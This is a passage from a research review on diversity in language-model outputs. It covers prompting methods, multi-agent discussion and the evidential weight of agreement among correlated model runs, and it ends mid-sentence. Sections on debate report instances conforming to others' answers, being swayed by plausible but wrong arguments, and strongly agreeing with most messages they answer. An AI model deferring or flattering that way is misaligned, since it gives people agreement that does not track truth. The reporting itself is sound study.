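| Rise in average embedding distance | – | 29.8% | 9.7% |
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The most common idea became less common, but the rise in the effective number of ideas could easily have been due to chance. The two rewordings had almost the same effect on ideas, even though the poet prompt increased embedding distance three times as much. A larger increase in embedding distance therefore does not mean that there are more new ideas.

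The embeddings of answers can move apart while the basic idea stays the same. For example, answers that compared time to a river might now compare it to a river of molten glass, a river under a parking lot and a river of unpaid bills. The share of the most common idea can also fall without any new ideas appearing. If three ideas go from shares of 70%, 20% and 10% to roughly a third each, the largest share has about halved, but there are still only three ideas. That helps someone who wants a balanced batch, but not someone looking for a missing argument.

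The labels could also have missed new ideas. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it, so three answers with a new comparison would have gone into the unclassifiable group. That group grew from 20% of answers to between 39% and 45%, but the experiment doesn't show whether it contains many rare ideas or merely many odd sentences.

### Saying what should differ

General encouragement did even less on opinion questions, where Yao found that an instruction to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect. Mentioning categories such as age, race and income without describing anyone also had a negligible effect. Giving runs different personality descriptions helped, but only about 37% as much as giving them different occupations.

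Part of the problem may be that "diverse" doesn't specify what should vary. Jain and colleagues based a prompting method on their scheme for sorting tasks by the kind of variety a user would want. The model first assigns each request to one of eight categories, then receives an instruction written for that category. For a mathematics problem, the instruction is to use different solution strategies, with a note that there is only one correct answer. For creative writing, it is to vary elements such as genre, theme and point of view. For advice and opinions, the relevant difference is in views or perspectives.

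The researchers checked the categories against the judgments of 22 people on 105 pairs of answers. Judge models whose instructions specified which kind of difference mattered correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with people's majority view of whether two answers were meaningfully different, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. However, the method has a built-in advantage when the prompt and the judge's instructions contain the same criterion, because the judge then measures exactly the kind of change that the prompt was meant to produce.

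Asking for "different views" on a philosophical question is still too vague, because fifty essays could satisfy the request with one stock argument for yes and one for no. A stricter criterion would count two arguments as different only if a reasonable person could accept one and reject the other. By that standard, the account of free will as acting on desires you endorse is different from the account of it as responding to reasons.

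### Why parallel runs can't avoid one another

However good the instruction is, a parallel run can't follow "give an argument that the others haven't given", because it has no access to the others. Each answer yᵢ is a draw from p(y | prompt). When one run writes several answers in a row, the k-th is a draw from

p(yₖ | prompt, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

so the earlier answers can make their own repetition less likely. Take the model that gives four arguments with probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Four parallel runs produce all four arguments with probability 24 × 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.05, or about 1.3%. A single run that perfectly obeyed an instruction not to repeat itself would produce all four every time.

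In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on school mathematics problems. When Qwen3-8B was run in parallel, 34.7% of the arithmetic steps in a set of solutions were distinct. When the researchers showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for a new one, 79.8% were distinct, and accuracy stayed at 91%. With the same method, the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 94% to 73%. Asking for several solutions in a single reply also increased variety, but those replies contained only two to four solutions instead of about five, and smaller sets have less room for repetition.

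Yao's results extend the finding to opinions. After a model's first answer, Yao asked two neutral follow-ups, such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?" The follow-ups increased the distance between opinions in all seven models, even without personas. In samples of equal size, the most detailed personas increased the number of opinion categories by 82% with follow-ups, compared with 46% when each persona answered only once.

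Asking for a long sequence also has drawbacks. In pilot runs, Kim and colleagues found that several models left out essays or cut them short when asked for more than three at once in a structured format. Even the complete sets in their study contained only about half of the distinct human arguments. A list also doesn't show how often the model would give each argument by default. For example, a model that gives argument A in 70% of separate runs might list A, B, C and D once each.

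### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of the loss of variety to raters' preference for typical text, proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model to sample, say, five answers from the full range of possible answers and to give each a numerical probability. In one variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

Their explanation is that training makes a model give the most typical response to any request. The typical response to "tell me a joke" is one well-known joke. If the request is for a set of jokes with their probabilities, the typical response is a spread of jokes, which should resemble the spread the model learned before post-training.

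In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased it further, and the larger models gained more than the smaller ones. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
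|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that lists help without probabilities. The sets of answers were most varied when one prompt asked for all the answers, rather than one or two at a time.

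The model also generates the probabilities as text; they aren't read from its sampling process. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that most tests of verbalized sampling have measured either diversity or the match with frequencies the model had already learned. A probability of 0.05 for an argument about free will is weak evidence of how many philosophers accept it. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yao tried verbalized sampling, so its value for generating arguments is still unknown. Its most promising feature here looks like the request for unlikely answers, since the arguments missing from a batch tend to be the unlikely ones.

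### Plans, positions and sources

Another approach is to start each run from its own plan. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a two-stage method that samples a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes the full answer in a second call at the normal temperature. The extra randomness affects the choice of what to write but not the grammar. Because the plans are still sampled independently, the most likely ones will recur.

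Assigning a position is more reliable. A model told to argue that free will is an illusion will usually do so, even if it would rarely choose that view itself. But someone has to know the position already, and assigning it doesn't guarantee new reasons. In the newspaper debates, models defending assigned arguments still repeated one another's sub-arguments. Assigning a persona instead leaves the model to work out more of the position itself, but risks producing stereotyped views.

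Researchers have also varied the prompt in ways unrelated to its content, for instance by having the model write a random string first. This may help a model imitate a fair coin, but a random string contains no information that would lead the model to a neglected argument. Varying the language in which a model reasons before it answers is a more substantial change. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, report that answers pooled from runs that reasoned in different languages were more varied and covered a broader range of cultural knowledge and values.

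Retrieved sources can supply material that the model wouldn't have produced from memory, and they increased the variety of factual claims in the study by Wright and colleagues. The choice of passages matters, because runs that all receive the same ones have another reason to give similar arguments. *DIVERGE* (2026) lists standard ways to vary the material, such as searching with several versions of the query and favoring passages that differ from those already chosen. In its tests, simply adding a diversity prompt to a retrieval system gave poor results.

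### Several model families

Different models tend to produce different arguments, so pooling their essays should reveal more of them. In the newspaper debates, the five models' diverse sets together covered more of the human arguments than any one model's set did, but the pool also contained five times as many essays. A single model writing that many essays would probably have achieved some of the same gain.

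Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the total at 50 answers. They scored 18 open models on *diversity coverage*, which adds up the quality scores of a set's distinct answers and divides by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. On 1,000 real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8%. Taking 25 answers from each of the two best models raised the score to 25.6%, but on a second set of requests the same approach lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6%. Choosing the best model for each request would have given 33.0% on the first set and 59.6% on the second.

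So with a fixed number of answers, mixing models helps only a little unless one knows which model suits the question. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this, and it reached 26.3% on held-out requests of the first kind. The models were small and medium-sized open models, and few of the requests were philosophical. A mix is still a reasonable hedge for someone who can't tell in advance which model will do best.

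### Variety and quality

All these methods push a model away from its most probable answers, which are often probable because they are good. Zhang and colleagues found that lists and verbalized sampling lowered the quality of creative writing somewhat, though less in larger models. Quality also fell when they asked for too many answers at once. In Liu and colleagues' study, the model with the best overall coverage gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality score of 3.0. Choosing the best model for each request gave about 39 distinct answers, with an average score of 4.5.

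Jain and colleagues argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come partly from poor measurement. A general measure of diversity counts unwanted changes, such as a different answer to a problem with one solution, and those changes lower quality. When they defined diversity and quality according to the task, the evidence for a trade-off weakened.

Automatic evaluators tend to prefer common arguments, so on contested questions, a low score for a rare argument may mean that the argument is bad or only that it is unfamiliar. It makes more sense to ask separately whether the argument addresses the question, whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and whether its factual claims are true, because a reader can answer these questions without liking the argument.

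### Fifty essays on free will

Suppose someone wants fifty essays on whether people can have free will if earlier events fix everything they do. Fifty runs of the plain prompt would mostly repeat the same argument. Writing all fifty in one run could avoid the repetition but would probably produce worse or incomplete essays. A compromise is to plan the arguments in sequence, then write the essays in parallel.

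Five models from different developers each make two lists of twelve main arguments, one without a role and one in a role such as a criminal court judge. The prompt states that two arguments are different only if a reasonable person could accept one and reject the other, and it asks for some that the model would rarely give. A follow-up asks what is missing. Someone with philosophical training then merges the duplicates and picks twenty arguments. The essays come from separate runs, at the default temperature:

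| Essays | How to produce them | What they should add | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Plain question, two runs per model | The default arguments | Count the main arguments and their shares |
| 20 | One listed argument per run, four runs per model | Arguments that the models know but rarely choose | See whether each essay defends its assigned argument or drifts back to a default one |
| 10 | A different philosophical text for each run, two runs per model | Arguments missing from the lists | Compare them with all 120 listed arguments |
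| 10 | One argument for all ten: five runs of one model and one run of each of the five | Different reasons for the same conclusion | Compare the sub-arguments in the two groups of five |

The last row tests whether using several models makes the reasons more varied. If the five essays from different models share as many reasons as the five from a single model, the mix has not added variety. With groups this small, only a large difference would be convincing, so the test would need to be repeated with other arguments.

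The baseline for the whole design is fifty plain essays, ten from each of the same models. A judge model from a sixth developer can decide which arguments are the same, and a philosopher should check about a hundred of its decisions, mostly close cases. To use invented figures, if the plain essays contained six main arguments and the designed set contained 26, the design would have found at least 20 more. If a reader who didn't know where the essays came from rejected seven of those 20 as confused or off the subject, the gain would be 13.

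It would also help if the philosopher listed the main positions in the debate before reading any essays. Counting how many of those positions appear in the first two groups shows how much the models can produce unaided, and the third group shows how much the texts contribute. Only the ten plain essays indicate which arguments the models favor, because the arguments in the others were assigned or came from a source.

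## What happens when instances read one another

Many systems let instances read one another's answers before settling on a final one, in the hope that they will correct mistakes and build on one another's ideas. The final answers are then no longer independent draws. If two instances agree at the end, the same weights may have made the same argument likely in both, or one instance may have influenced the other.

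### Influence and common origin

Researchers can't tell from the rate of agreement alone whether one instance copied another or would have given the same argument anyway. In the four-argument model from earlier, two separate runs agree 52.5% of the time. If the second run reads the first, copies its argument 40% of the time and otherwise answers independently, they agree 71.5% of the time (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.525). Two separate runs of a more repetitive model, which gives the four arguments with probabilities of 0.84, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, also agree 71.5% of the time. To detect influence, researchers need to know what each instance would have answered without the messages.

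Influence also has different effects within a group and across many groups. If every instance copies the first speaker, each group ends with one argument, but over many groups the shares of arguments A, B, C and D are still 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Following the majority also reduces variety across groups. Suppose three instances draft separately and adopt any argument that at least two of them share, choosing at random if all three differ. They then settle on A in 82% of groups and on D in fewer than 3%.

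### Equals, leaders and separate drafts

In an open discussion among equals, each instance reads what the others have written and replies. In a group with a leader, one instance assigns subjects and sums up while the rest respond. In the nominal group technique, each instance writes a first draft alone before the discussion starts. This technique comes from research on human groups, where people lose ideas while listening to others.

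*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared such arrangements on an open-ended task, writing research proposals on 20 topics in AI. Each group discussed a topic and produced one proposal, and each topic had 50 separate sessions. The study therefore measures how much the proposals from different discussions vary, not whether the members of one group still disagree at the end.

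The main measure, the Vendi score, applies the formula for the effective number to embeddings. The researchers put the similarity of every pair of proposals into a table, divide it by the number of proposals, and compute the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how the variation divides among independent directions:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Identical proposals score 1, and *n* completely dissimilar ones score *n*. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and score about 1.4, even if their ideas are different. The scores are therefore useful for comparing groups but are not counts of ideas. In 87% of comparisons, they matched the majority judgment of five doctoral students about which of two sets was more diverse.

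Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-V3 for every member. The table gives the score for all topics pooled and the average score within a topic.

| Group | Pooled | Within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers as equals | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| A senior leader with collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| A mix of senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 |
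| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

The groups of early-career equals had the highest pooled score. Chen and colleagues attribute the other groups' lower scores to authority, but the pooled scores don't fit that explanation well, since the groups with a leader came second. The study has two figures for groups without distinct roles, taken from different tests, and one would rank those groups last while the other would rank them first.

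In the transcripts, followers stayed close to the leader. Their turns had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, on a scale where 1 means identical. In groups of equals, the average similarity between later turns and the first speaker's opening was 0.44. In a session on reinforcement learning, the leader assigned one follower the trade-off between exploring and exploiting and the other the problem of scale. Neither suggested another direction, and the final proposal was about scalable control. The followers may have been obeying more than deferring, because the leader had told them what to discuss. The groups of equals also wrote about 1,200 words per session, compared with 340 from the leader's followers, so the equals' final proposals had more material to draw on.

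### The label and the structure

Chen and colleagues tested whether the persona "senior expert" or the position of leader reduces variety by removing the leader and varying only the description. In these flat discussions, senior personas scored 3.02 and junior ones 2.89, a small difference in the opposite direction from what we would expect if seniority reduced variety. Giving directive rather than exploratory instructions made no clear difference. But at all three temperatures tested, groups with a leader scored lower than groups without roles.

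This is reasonable evidence that the same persona can have different effects depending on who reads and directs whom. So when a discussion among assigned personas shows little variety, the personas may not be the only cause. This evidence doesn't explain the low score of the experts from different fields, who had no designated leader.

Mixing models provides another test. If all members share one model, a group may lack variety because that model plays every role in much the same way. Chen and colleagues replaced the single model with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, one per member:

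| Group | One model | Three models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from different fields, 5 topics | 2.20 | 2.94 | +34% |
| Leader with collaborators, 5 topics | 2.29 | 2.62 | +15% |
| Early-career equals, 5 topics | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |
| Early-career equals, 20 topics | 2.76 | 3.40 | +23% |

The evidence in the first three rows is too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that mixing different models breaks up a consensus created by authority but adds no variety among equals. The 15% gain and the 4% fall could both be chance. The mixed groups in those rows covered five topics with 25 sessions each, while the baseline covered 20 topics with 50 sessions each. In the last row, where the topics and the number of sessions match, mixing models raised variety among equals on 19 of the 20 topics.

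Even the 34% is doubtful, because it depends on the baseline of 2.20. A later comparison in the same study gives 3.09 for DeepSeek-V3 in groups with the same roles, size and form of discussion. Against that baseline, the three models would have slightly reduced variety. The matched test among equals is the most reliable of the four, and it favors mixing models whether or not any group member has authority.

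Separate drafting gave discussions a more varied start, but groups could still discard ideas when they had to write one proposal, and the advantage didn't always last. With DeepSeek-V3 playing senior researchers, groups that drafted separately scored 2.67 within a topic, compared with 3.13 for groups whose members read the full history from the beginning, and they scored lower on all 20 topics. With junior personas, the two arrangements scored nearly the same. With GPT-5.1, separate drafting scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 for standard discussion and 2.82 for the full-history version.

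### Long conversations without a topic

A discussion that lasts only a few rounds has little time to narrow. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three instances talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, task or assigned role. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each. They embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds and measured each block's cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the first block.

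Vocabulary kept growing, but the distance from the start soon leveled off, averaging only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. A conversation can cover many subjects that are all equally far from where it began, so this leveling off alone doesn't prove that the range of ideas shrank. The Vendi score, which doesn't depend on the starting point, did fall, but only by 0.020 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

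Kong and colleagues compared six open Reddit discussions with model conversations of equal length on the same topics. The human threads moved further from their openings, by 0.140 on average, and their Vendi score was 0.313 higher. Six threads are a small sample, and people on Reddit bring in news and personal experience that a closed group of models lacks.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, including other prompts, more instances, different models in one group and random disturbances. None reliably broadened the range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each one degenerated into its own repeated nonsense. Most conditions had just three runs per model, so the study could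 have missed a modest benefit.

A single model reading its own earlier output showed the same early movement and then leveled off, so the pattern doesn't require a second instance. When the researchers altered a small Llama model's internal activity to make it less likely to agree, a measure of compliance fell by 58%, but the conversations converged as before. Kong and colleagues suggest that the text itself causes the convergence. Some attention components detect earlier passages that resemble the current one and raise the probability of whatever followed them, so phrases common in the conversation become more likely to return.

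Outside input might help if a closed conversation runs short of material. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that their human owners set up and steer. Over several weeks, each agent's posts became less varied and the agents became slightly more alike. Some agents' posts stayed unusually varied, and interviews and a survey linked this to owners who supplied broad material and changed it when the posts became repetitive. The study is observational, so those owners may also differ in other ways that explain the variety.

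### Returning to earlier arguments in a debate

Those studies compare whole texts, while *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) compares individual arguments from debates on 71 university debating championship motions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated each motion over eight turns in six languages. Another model extracted up to four arguments from each turn. Each argument's score was its highest cosine similarity to any argument from an earlier turn.

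Chinese was the only language with more repetition than English under all three embedding models, by about 0.05. Much of the gap probably comes from how the embeddings represent Chinese. When Lai translated 30 of the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009 under the main embedding model. The gap was 0.014 when the English debates used for comparison had also gone through translation, so the content may also differ slightly.

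Instructing instances to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect or trade-off in each turn lowered the score in every language, by 0.015 to 0.025 under the main embedding model. This fits the earlier finding that instances repeat themselves less when they can see what came before and have a reason not to repeat it.

The score is an imperfect measure of repetition because, like the unique rate, it depends on how many other arguments there are to match. It therefore tends to rise during a debate even if nobody repeats anything. It also can't distinguish a restatement from a rebuttal, because a rebuttal has to mention the claim it attacks. When people labeled 200 pairs of arguments for repetition, their labels correlated only weakly with the score (0.195). Lai therefore uses it for averages over many debates, not for judging particular arguments.

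### Better reasons or deference

One forum user passed answers back and forth between GPT-5, which defended moral realism (the view that some moral claims are objectively true), and Claude Opus 4.1, which rejected it. Opus eventually conceded. GPT-5 may have had the better argument, but Opus might also have conceded to a worse one, or changed its answer if the user had just asked again.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated some of these possibilities. Five instances of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions. The answer changed in 37.0% of cases when the instance reconsidered alone, in 46.9% when it saw the others' answers, and in 50.6% when it also saw their reasoning. A study that counted all the changes after discussion as persuasion would therefore have been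 wrong about most of them.

In 29.3% of the 3,277 cases where an instance kept its answer after reconsidering alone, it switched to another instance's answer without seeing any reasons. In another 487 cases, it switched only after seeing the reasoning. Of those 487 switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. These cases may have been unusually hard, since the instance hadn't switched when it reconsidered alone or saw only the other answer. Even so, instances can be persuaded by bad reasoning.

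In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues showed a model a wrong answer with different kinds of support. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates at which the model was misled are higher than in ordinary discussion.

| Support for the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopts it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
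| General text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o was swayed even by text that only looked like reasoning, while such text made DeepSeek less likely to switch. All three models adopted the answer most often when it came with a specific argument, which suggests that they used the argument's content, though the texts also differed in length. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found a related difference on logic problems, where weaker models could defer to the consensus and stronger ones were better at following good arguments.

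Contested questions have no answer key, but the same comparison can work if a philosopher first judges the arguments. An instance would answer a question on free will and then answer again after receiving one of the following:

| What the instance receives | What extra changes, compared with the row above, would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | (baseline for instability) |
| Another instance's conclusion | Deference to the conclusion |
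| The conclusion with irrelevant text | Response to the appearance of an argument |
| The conclusion with a relevant but flawed argument | Response to content, whether or not it is sound |
| The conclusion with a good argument of equal length | Response to the quality of the reasons |

The test should give instances on each side equally good arguments for the other side. If these persuade opponents of free will but not its defenders, the instances may simply be returning to the position the model usually takes.

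*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) comes closest to testing how instances affect one another on contested questions. Models answered 50 survey questions on political and social issues alone, then discussed them in groups of two or three. In 92% to 97% of comparisons, the chosen answer was the same after the discussion as before. Many of the models probably agreed from the start, so the unchanged answers don't show that they were stubborn. With no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. Most of the final agreement must have existed before the discussion, which suggests that it came more from the models' common origin than from their influence on one another.

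The level of agreement in the models' replies depended heavily on their instructions. Strong agreement appeared in at least 70% of replies when the models were told to seek common ground, but in fewer than 20% when they were told to stress-test each position. Under the second instruction, 12% of replies leaned toward disagreement in pairs of the same model and 44% in pairs of different models, yet models in both kinds of pair rarely changed their answers. Frequent objections in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that either model has changed its position.

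Qian also compared real arguments with filler of similar length. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the rating from another model, Inkling, rarely changed. So an argument can make a model agree less strongly with its own reasons without changing its conclusion.

### Arguments absent from the drafts

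In one of Qian's debates, for example, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. But Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its statement. A count of conclusions would show no change, even though the discussion improved the argument, or at least made it more careful.

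*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models were more willing to accept harm to one person to benefit others when they discussed moral dilemmas in groups than when they answered alone. But such a shift can happen without any new arguments, if the models give different weight to familiar ones.

In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, instances changed their answers roughly 2,630 times after reading the others' reasoning, but only 38 of those changes led to an answer that none of the others had given. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so few new answers were possible, and an instance could give a new argument without giving a new answer.

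Researchers would also have to rule out ordinary sampling before crediting discussion with a new argument. Suppose three instances each write a draft and then four more messages, making 15 texts. An argument with a 5% chance of appearing in any one text has a 14% chance of appearing in at least one of the three drafts, but a 54% chance of appearing in at least one of 15 separate drafts. If it first appears late in the discussion, that may be only because the instances wrote more text. A fair test would compare the discussion with 15 separate drafts, which neither Qian nor Lai does.

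## How much agreement among instances is worth as evidence

If ninety of a hundred instances give the same answer about free will, how much that should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would have been to agree on that answer if it were false. A hundred people who think for themselves would rarely agree that widely on a false answer, but a hundred runs of one model might do so almost as readily as they agree on a true one. The agreement among runs may therefore be much weaker evidence than a 90 to 10 vote among those people.

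### The jury theorem and its condition

The standard case for trusting majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero as the group grows.

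The theorem requires voters to be independent given the correct answer. Good voters often agree because they all respond to the truth, and the theorem allows this. But once we know the correct answer, learning that one voter got it wrong must not make it more likely that another did.

Runs of one model break this condition, even though they are independent given the model. Suppose a model answers correctly in 90% of runs on 70% of the questions, and in 10% of runs on the rest. A single run is then right 66% of the time. The majority answer from a large batch is right 70% of the time, because it is whichever answer the model favors, and more runs can't improve on that. Numerical estimates have the same limit. In the Fermi questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, averaging many runs would cancel the errors specific to each run but leave the error common to all of them.

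### The effective number of independent votes

The correlation between voters' errors, *r*, gives a rough measure of how much a group's votes are worth. If a correct vote counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* votes has variance

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent votes:

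m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 votes and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. However large the group, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | 10 votes | 100 votes | 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The invented model belongs in the row for 0.6. Its chance of being right has a variance of 0.134 across questions, and a single vote has a variance of 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.224. The correlation between runs is the first variance divided by the second, or 0.60, so a thousand runs of this model are worth fewer than two independent votes.

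### Nine judges from seven developers

Developers often have a panel of models grade other models' answers, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it is to choose which of two hypotheses is the better explanation. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the correct answer.

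Kohli also estimated how well the same models would have done if their errors had been independent. For each correct label, he counted how often each model gave each possible label, with separate counts for items with high, moderate and low human agreement. He then simulated the models' votes by drawing them independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item.

| | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Explanations (AlphaNLI) |
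|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The majority vote scored about 8 to 22 points below the simulated panel. On two of the datasets, it also did clearly worse than the best single model, although nobody could have identified that model without the answer key. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another.

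Unanimous agreement among the models was weaker evidence than it would have been among independent judges. On the first dataset, all nine models gave the same label for 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Choosing models from different developers helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18.

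Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same items. This comparison favors people, because the answer chosen by the most people is counted as correct. On some of the models' shared "errors", the models may have been right and the crowd wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models supplied only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguous items can't explain most of the dependence among the models.

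Kohli could calculate the correlation of errors only because all of these tasks have answer keys, so the figure of two effective votes can't be applied to a question like free will, which has none. The study also used different models, each giving one answer. Runs of a single model have more in common, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence.

Stock recommendations can be checked against later prices. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models worth 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that Zhang calculates for independent voters.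 Most of the correlation comes from the models' shared habit of recommending "buy", because models that nearly always do so will be right and wrong together. Unanimous "buy" recommendations were right only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the base rate at which the stocks rose. The data cover one market over nine months, but they show that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence when it could have been predicted without looking at the question.

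### Ten witnesses and ten runs

The difference is easiest to see in the odds. Suppose that a witness is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, and that the listener begins with no view. If the witness answers yes, the odds move from even to 7 to 3. If ten such witnesses all answer yes, and their errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3:

(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784

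The listener should be about 99.98% confident.

If a model favors the true side on 70% of questions and always gives the side it favors, ten unanimous runs are no stronger evidence than one. The first run reveals which side the model favors, and the other nine were certain to match it. The listener should therefore be only 70% confident in that side, the same as after the first run.

Real models are less consistent. For the model that gives its favored answer in 90% of runs, one run produces odds of 1.9 to 1, and ten unanimous runs produce odds of 2.3 to 1. The nine extra runs help only by nearly ruling out that the first answer was a fluke of sampling.

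A second model provides more evidence than further runs of the first, unless the two always favor the same side. If each favors the true side on 70% of questions and their errors are independent, the odds that a side they both favor is true are 49 to 9, or 5.4 to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's first dataset, the odds are about 3.3 to 1. This is a modest gain over the 2.3 to 1 from the first model alone, but further runs of that model could not provide it.

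On contested questions, the 70% figure is a guess, because a model's accuracy on questions with known answers may not carry over to a question like free will. If its leaning on such questions is right only half the time, even a million unanimous runs would not change the odds.

### Philosophers on dependent believers

Philosophers have discussed a human version of this problem, in which an outsider has to decide how much weight to give people who believe something because others do. They often borrow an image from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) of a reader who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. In section 265, Wittgenstein compares someone who tries to justify a translation by consulting an imaginary dictionary to this reader, and argues that a justification has to appeal to something independent.

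The remark is part of a longer argument, reconstructed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, that no language could be intelligible only to its speaker. That argument is about what makes the use of a word correct, not how to weigh testimony, but the newspapers are still a good comparison for parallel runs. A second run can reveal that the first was an unlucky draw, just as a second copy of a newspaper can reveal a misprint in the first, but it can't reveal a mistake that both copies or both runs share.

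Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies the idea to testimony. He asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. His examples include a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumor that someone hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

Goldman makes the point precisely with probabilities. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X* and *Y* be two people who believe it. Their joint testimony changes the odds on *H* by the factor

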